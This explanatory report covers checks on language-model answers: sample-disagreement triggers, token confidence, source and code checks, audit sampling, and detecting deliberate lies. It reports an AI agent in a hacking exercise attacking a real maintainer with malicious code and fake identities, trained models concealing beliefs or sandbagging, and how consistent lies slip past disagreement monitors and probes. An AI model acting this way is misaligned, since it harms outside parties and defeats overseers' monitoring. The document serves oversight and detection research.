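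A second model from another company is probably worth adding for open factual questions, but on multiple-choice questions it is likely to repeat many of the first model's errors. Designers can measure this overlap by running the second model on every calibration question where the first model's samples all gave the same wrong answer.

### Token-level confidence

Ten samples can all agree both when the model gives an answer 90% of the time and when it gives it 99.9% of the time. The probability of the token that decides the answer distinguishes the two cases, and checking it takes almost no extra compute because the model has already calculated it.

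Token probabilities fail as a warning signal when the model gives a wrong answer a probability close to 1. They can also fail after a long chain of thought, because by then the reasoning has usually determined the final answer. Signals of this kind did only slightly better than chance in Tan and colleagues' tests on self-consistent errors and in *The Alignment Tax*. Token probabilities are therefore useful for ranking unanimous answers, but a low-risk score doesn't mean an answer is safe.

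A model's judgment of its own answer has similar limits. Ding compared three signals on 50 science questions answered by GPT-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among samples, 0.21 for the model's stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. Combining signals gave 0.30, no better than agreement alone, though it slightly lowered the risk averaged over all levels of coverage. With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable.

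### Documents and tests

A document or a test can expose an error that every model makes. If ten samples all contain the claim that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, a drug reference will contradict it. The system should search for the source itself instead of trusting the model's citation, then check that the passage supports the claim. If it finds nothing relevant, it should treat the answer as unverified.

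In law, looking up a citation catches only some of the errors. About half of the legal rules that models cited in their written answers about Colombian law were correct, and the rest were either the wrong rule or invented. A database search exposes an invented rule, but a person or a model has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't apply. Several of the hardest multiple-choice questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Providing those texts could have helped the models answer, whereas drawing more samples could not.

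Access to documents doesn't guarantee a right answer. Manrique and colleagues cite a study in which commercial legal research tools that look up sources gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time. The check should therefore be separate from the step that writes the answer, because otherwise a single misreading of the source could affect both.

The simplest check for code is to run it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) classified 2,542 cases in which models made something up in response to a coding request. In 47% of them, the code would fail to install, import or compile. In another 43%, it would compile and run, and the only sign of the problem would be a false claim. Those cases need a test of the claim itself, such as timing a program that supposedly runs faster than theory allows.

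Running code also catches inventions that a second model might repeat. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), more than one model invented 55% of the nonexistent modules for the Rust programming language, compared with 25% of other invented items. A compiler rejects a missing module even if several models invented it. But an attacker can publish a harmful package under a name that models tend to invent, so the system should accept only packages on an approved list.

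### How checks combine

A second check is valuable only for the errors that the trigger misses. The service described in the section on human reviewers gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 5,000 are wrong. Its trigger catches 3,000 of those errors. The table compares two possible additions, each of which catches 2,500 errors when used alone:

| | Check X catches | Check X misses | Check Y catches | Check Y misses |
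|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger catches | 2,400 | 600 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Trigger misses | 100 | 1,900 | 1,500 | 500 |

Adding X raises the number of errors caught from 3,000 to 3,100. Adding Y raises it to 4,500.

Suppose each check also raises false alarms on 5% of the 88,000 correct answers that the trigger lets through, or 4,400. With X, reviewers get 4,500 extra cases, of which 100 (2.2%) are wrong. That is the same error rate as among all the answers the trigger let through, so the service could do as well by picking cases at random. With Y, reviewers get 5,900 extra cases, and 25% of them are wrong.

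A check that mostly catches errors the disagreement trigger already catches could have a similar AUROC, measured on all answers, to one that catches errors the samples agree on. The designer should therefore test each check only on the calibration cases that the trigger would let through, and compare the share of wrong answers it flags with the share of right ones. Token probability may add little to the trigger, because it mostly detects errors that also vary between samples. A document check is more likely to catch errors that the samples repeat.

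Weighting can't correct errors that all the checks miss. When Kohli applied established weighting methods to the nine judges' votes, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. But signals whose errors differ can combine well, as agreement and stated confidence did in Del and colleagues' tests of reasoning models.

### Random audits

A random audit can find errors that no other check was designed to catch. Reviewers take a random sample of the answers that the system didn't flag and check each one carefully. If a share p of the unflagged answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n is (1 - p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. If reviewers find no errors in 300 answers, the team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among unflagged answers is below about 1%.

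For other rates p, the number of audits needed is the n that solves (1 - p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/p. The table assumes three minutes per audit.

| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed, with no errors found | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 7 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 hours |

One error in 300 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, and a plan that allows for one error needs 473 audits to rule out 1%. The team has to choose the plan in advance, because continuing an audit until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level. It should also choose a generous sample size, because even if the true rate is only 0.5%, 300 audits will find no errors just 22% of the time.

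These figures assume that reviewers recognize every error. If they notice only 80%, an audit of 300 answers that finds no errors shows that the error rate is below about 1.25%. Planting errors in the audit, as in the review queue, can measure how many the reviewers miss.

### Detecting drift and updating the threshold

Regular audits can reveal drift, a change in the error rate after the team sets the threshold. The invented service sends out 90,000 unflagged answers a day, of which 2.2% are wrong. If reviewers audit 50 of these a day, they will find about 33 errors in a month, and chance alone will rarely push the count above 45. If a model update doubles the error rate, they will find about 67. A single day's audits would reveal little about the change, since the expected count rises only from about one error to two.

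Audits also provide new labels for checking the threshold. Because the audited answers are a random sample of what the system sends out, the team can use them with the exact bound from the section on thresholds to test whether the current threshold, or a stricter one, still meets the target. The team can use reviewers' decisions on flagged cases to check whether a looser threshold would be safe.

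Reviewers see all 10,000 flagged cases but only one in 1,800 of the others. If the team simply pooled a day's labels from both sets, they would show an error rate of about 30%, when the true rate is 5%. To estimate the true rate, the team needs to count each audited answer from the unflagged cases as 1,800 answers, or sample the flagged cases at one in 1,800 too.

Audits can't reliably stop a single catastrophic error. An unflagged answer has only a one in 1,800 chance of being audited, usually after someone has received it. Even if 3,000 audits found no errors, the system could still be giving about 90 wrong answers a day. If one wrong answer could kill a patient, the system needs to check every answer of that kind against a reliable source or with a qualified person before sending it.

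## Deliberately deceptive answers

A model that knows the truth and has a reason to hide it can give the same false answer every time, whereas a model that doesn't know the answer guesses, and its guesses vary. For example, if a model knew that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C but had a goal that the wrong answer would serve, all ten samples could name G12D. A disagreement trigger would miss this lie, just as it misses an honest error that every sample repeats.

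*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Comparing a model's samples can't establish what it believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might know this is false, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the reply as a reflex without believing it either way, and its samples would look the same in all three cases.

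### When repeated samples reveal a lie

Disagreement still helps if the model lies only some of the time. Suppose each sample is a lie with probability p, independently of the others, and the lie is always the same. The system draws ten samples and sends out the first one unless the others differ too much. If the first sample is a lie, the other nine all repeat it with probability p^9.

| Chance of a lie in each sample | All nine others repeat the lie | At least seven of the nine repeat it |
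|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 99.99% |

The middle column gives the share of lies that avoid escalation when any disagreement triggers it. The last column gives the share when the trigger allows up to two dissenting samples, the limit that passed the exact test in the section on thresholds. If a model lies in half its samples, its lies would rarely avoid escalation under either trigger, but if it lies in 90% of them, they would usually avoid it under the looser one.

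Drawing more samples helps little when a model consistently lies. If it lies 99% of the time, the system needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one truthful answer. Even then, as with honest errors, a single dissenting answer would be weak evidence.

Rare lies create a different problem for a trigger that tolerates some dissent. At p = 0.1, a lie in the first sample usually stands alone or nearly alone among true answers. A system that sent out the first sample and tolerated up to two dissenting samples would let 77% of these lies through, because the lies themselves would fall within the dissent limit. Sending out the most common answer instead avoids this.

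### Where the calculation fails

Samples drawn separately from the same prompt are independent, but the probability of a lie, p, can vary between questions. Suppose two models each lie in half of their answers. The first has a 50% chance of lying in every sample, while the second lies in every sample on half of the questions and never on the others. If the first of ten samples is a lie, the other nine all repeat it 0.2% of the time for the first model and 100% of the time for the second. The average lying rate is therefore a poor guide to how many lies a trigger would catch. The second pattern seems more likely in a model that lies for a purpose, since its reason to lie would usually depend on the question.

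An agent's runs are also not always independent of each other. If one run leaves notes, files or accounts that a later run can find, misconduct in the first makes misconduct in the second more likely.

The formula also assumes that the model's lies are all the same. A model that gives a different lie each time will disagree with itself even if it never tells the truth. If the most common lie makes up a share q of all the model's lies, the chance that nine more samples all repeat it is (pq)^9. For a model that always lies and gives its most common lie 80% of the time, this is 13%.

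Some lies vary little or not at all between samples. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so q is 1. A denial is also easy to repeat because it contains no invented details that could differ between samples. For example, one of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained for their tests reasoned that the user was a woman, but when asked, it told the user it had no information about their gender. Samples that all leave out the same inconvenient fact would agree for the same reason.

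### Misconduct that varied between runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

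Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs that went beyond the permitted scope. It ran the exercise 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so this happened in 21% of its runs. If the runs were independent and equally likely to go wrong, a sample of three would include at least one with misconduct about half the time, and a sample of ten would do so about 90% of the time. Comparing whole runs would therefore have had a good chance of exposing the behavior.

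However, the 21% is an average over runs with different conditions, and one run's misconduct may have contributed to another's. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed by permitted means. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

A comparison of samples just before the attack would have given a very different result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the most serious run, with simulated tools, from the point where the model was about to submit the code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they also added an explicit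 instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

The same misconduct can appear occasional across whole runs but consistent within one of them. Ten samples at the restart point would probably have agreed on attacking, though their details might have differed. A trigger that compares only the next action can therefore come too late. With the explicit instruction, ten samples would include at least one attack about 72% of the time.

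Järviniemi and colleagues found another kind of inconsistency, between what models say about an attack and whether they carry it out. When they questioned Mythos 5 separately with about four of the added pieces of information, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its rate of attack didn't fall. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people.

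A system could use this gap as a separate trigger for escalation. Before an irreversible action, it would give the same model the facts in a separate conversation, ask whether the action is permitted, and escalate if the answer conflicts with what the agent is about to do. The gap depends on how the question is worded, though, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. A model that lied consistently could also pass this check by giving matching answers in both conversations.

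Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was a simulated character, but it isn't clear that it was lying. Many of the reasons it gave were invalid. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the invalid reasons the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task, and the researchers call this motivated reasoning. The model may have believed the conclusion, in which case its claim was a biased error rather than a lie.

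The researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less. The 60% average is compatible with two patterns. If Mythos 5 had a 60% chance of attacking in every exercise, then after one attack, nine more samples of the same exercise would all repeat it only 1% of the time. If it always attacked in 60 of the exercises and never in the other 40, the nine samples would always repeat it.

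When Mythos 5 didn't attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task. Some of the variation between runs may therefore come from whether the model had an opportunity to attack. With fewer obstacles, more runs could agree on the wrong action, so disagreement would become a less useful signal for escalation as the misconduct became more common.

Newer Anthropic models did much better, with rates of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, but they also suspected more often that the exercise was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like a test.

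### Asking the model what it believes

A model's stated belief in its answer can sometimes reveal deception when the samples agree. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models report two numbers between 0 and 1 with each answer. Belief was how likely the answer was to be true, and commitment was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. An honest speaker normally defends a claim about as firmly as they believe it, but a liar can firmly defend a claim they don't believe.

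The models' commitment to their deceptive answers was higher than their reported belief in them. When the instructions called for a false answer but did not require maximum certainty, the three main models' average belief in their deceptive answers was 0.05 to 0.12, while their average commitment was 0.21 to 0.52. Two other benchmarks put the models under pressure or gave them conflicting aims, without any request for a falsehood. On both, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash had higher average commitment than average belief in their deceptive answers, by 0.03 to 0.31. In their other answers, belief was higher than commitment.

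This difference matters for human review because readers see how firmly the model states an answer, but not the probability the model assigns to it being true. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same prompt, people said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

Low reported belief detected deception with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the tests included instructions to answer falsely and up to 0.89 when they didn't. The 0.99 comes from pooling answers given under different instructions, so it may partly reflect the instructions. Without instructions to answer falsely, the AUROCs on the two benchmarks were 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Commitment was a weaker signal for Qwen, at 0.73 and 0.72.

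A system can also ask for the belief score in a separate conversation. Asad and colleagues did this by showing the same model its answer without the instructions that had produced it. In the scenarios where deception arose on its own, the average belief score was 0.16 to 0.56 for deceptive answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. This method takes one extra request instead of nine extra samples, and it can give different scores to answers on which all the samples agree.

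The labeling method makes these results look somewhat better than they would likely be in deployment. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, labeled which answers were deceptive, partly by reading the reasoning behind them, so the test favors deception that is visible in the reasoning. A model that openly reasons about misleading someone may also be unusually likely to report that its answer is false. A model that consistently deceives could misreport its belief too.

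Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant cue appeared. Two of these models reported high belief in their false answers, averaging 0.84 and 0.87. For one of the two, belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. Asad and colleagues suggest that these models behaved as though they believed the false answers. If so, the answers weren't lies by the definition above, but a user would receive the same wrong information.

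An attacker can also craft inputs that distort a model's measured uncertainty, so a low uncertainty score is weaker evidence that an answer is reliable when an untrusted person or document can influence the prompt.

### Signs of deception inside the model

Researchers have also looked for lies in a model's hidden states. The hope is that a model that knows the truth while stating something else will differ internally from one that is simply wrong. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tests this idea with a measure of how much of the activity in the hidden states lies outside its eight strongest patterns:

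R = 1 - (σ1 + ... + σ8) / (sum of all σ).

The σ values are singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, and each measures the strength of one pattern. A higher R means the activity is spread over more patterns, which Nyoma interprets as a sign of conflict between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

Nyoma trained one version of GPT-2, a small early language model, to give right answers normally and wrong ones on a cue. A second version learned only the wrong answers. When both gave the same wrong answers, R was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher in the version that had also learned the right ones. In a test with 34 facts on Phi-3-mini, a later model with 3.8 billion parameters, R perfectly separated lies from both honest answers and honest errors.

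A signal like this would make a distinction that disagreement can't, but perfect scores in small experiments are weak evidence that it would work in ordinary use. The prompts that led to lies differed in content from the honest ones, which could change the hidden states. In one test, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length and the separation was still perfect, but that rules out only length. In the smallest instruction-trained model, honest errors also had a higher R than correct answers, so the measure partly tracked uncertainty.

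In a harder test, Cooney and colleagues first tried four detectors on models instructed to lie about facts they knew. They then trained 13 models to conceal a belief or behavior, such as deliberately doing badly on mathematics questions in English, and checked that the hidden belief appeared in the models' reasoning. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Lies under instruction | Lies from training |
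|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply when asked if it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Token probabilities in replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, another model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other checks.

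Training explains only part of the drop. When the researchers used instructions instead of training to produce one of the same behaviors, concealing a belief about the user's gender, the first and third detectors still performed poorly, though the second scored 0.85. The first and third therefore seem to have learned to recognize particular kinds of lie that didn't include this one.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found the same problem across ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. A standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797. On questions where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it had learned, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe trained with instructions about dishonesty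 under pressure scored 0.697.

The 0.797 is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best probes after seeing the results. But probes trained on examples from the same set they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the hidden states contained usable information. Finding it is difficult without examples of the particular deception the system will face.

Examples of deliberate deception often come from models that researchers have told to lie, because instructed lies are easier to collect than spontaneous ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous lies. When the probes also had to identify the type of deception, those trained on instructed lies recognized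 only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

Luikham's probes for spontaneous lies scored only 0.604 on hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. A semantic entropy probe can give a useful warning at that point, but detecting lies would probably require generating the answer first.

Even a weak detector can make human review more efficient if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 unanimous answers are lies, and a detector catches 31% of the lies while flagging 1% of the honest answers, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Reviewers would get 31 lies and 999 honest answers among those flagged, or about one lie in 33, compared with one in 1,000 if they picked answers at random. The detector would still miss 69 lies, so the system would also need random audits and a trusted model to check some unanimous answers.
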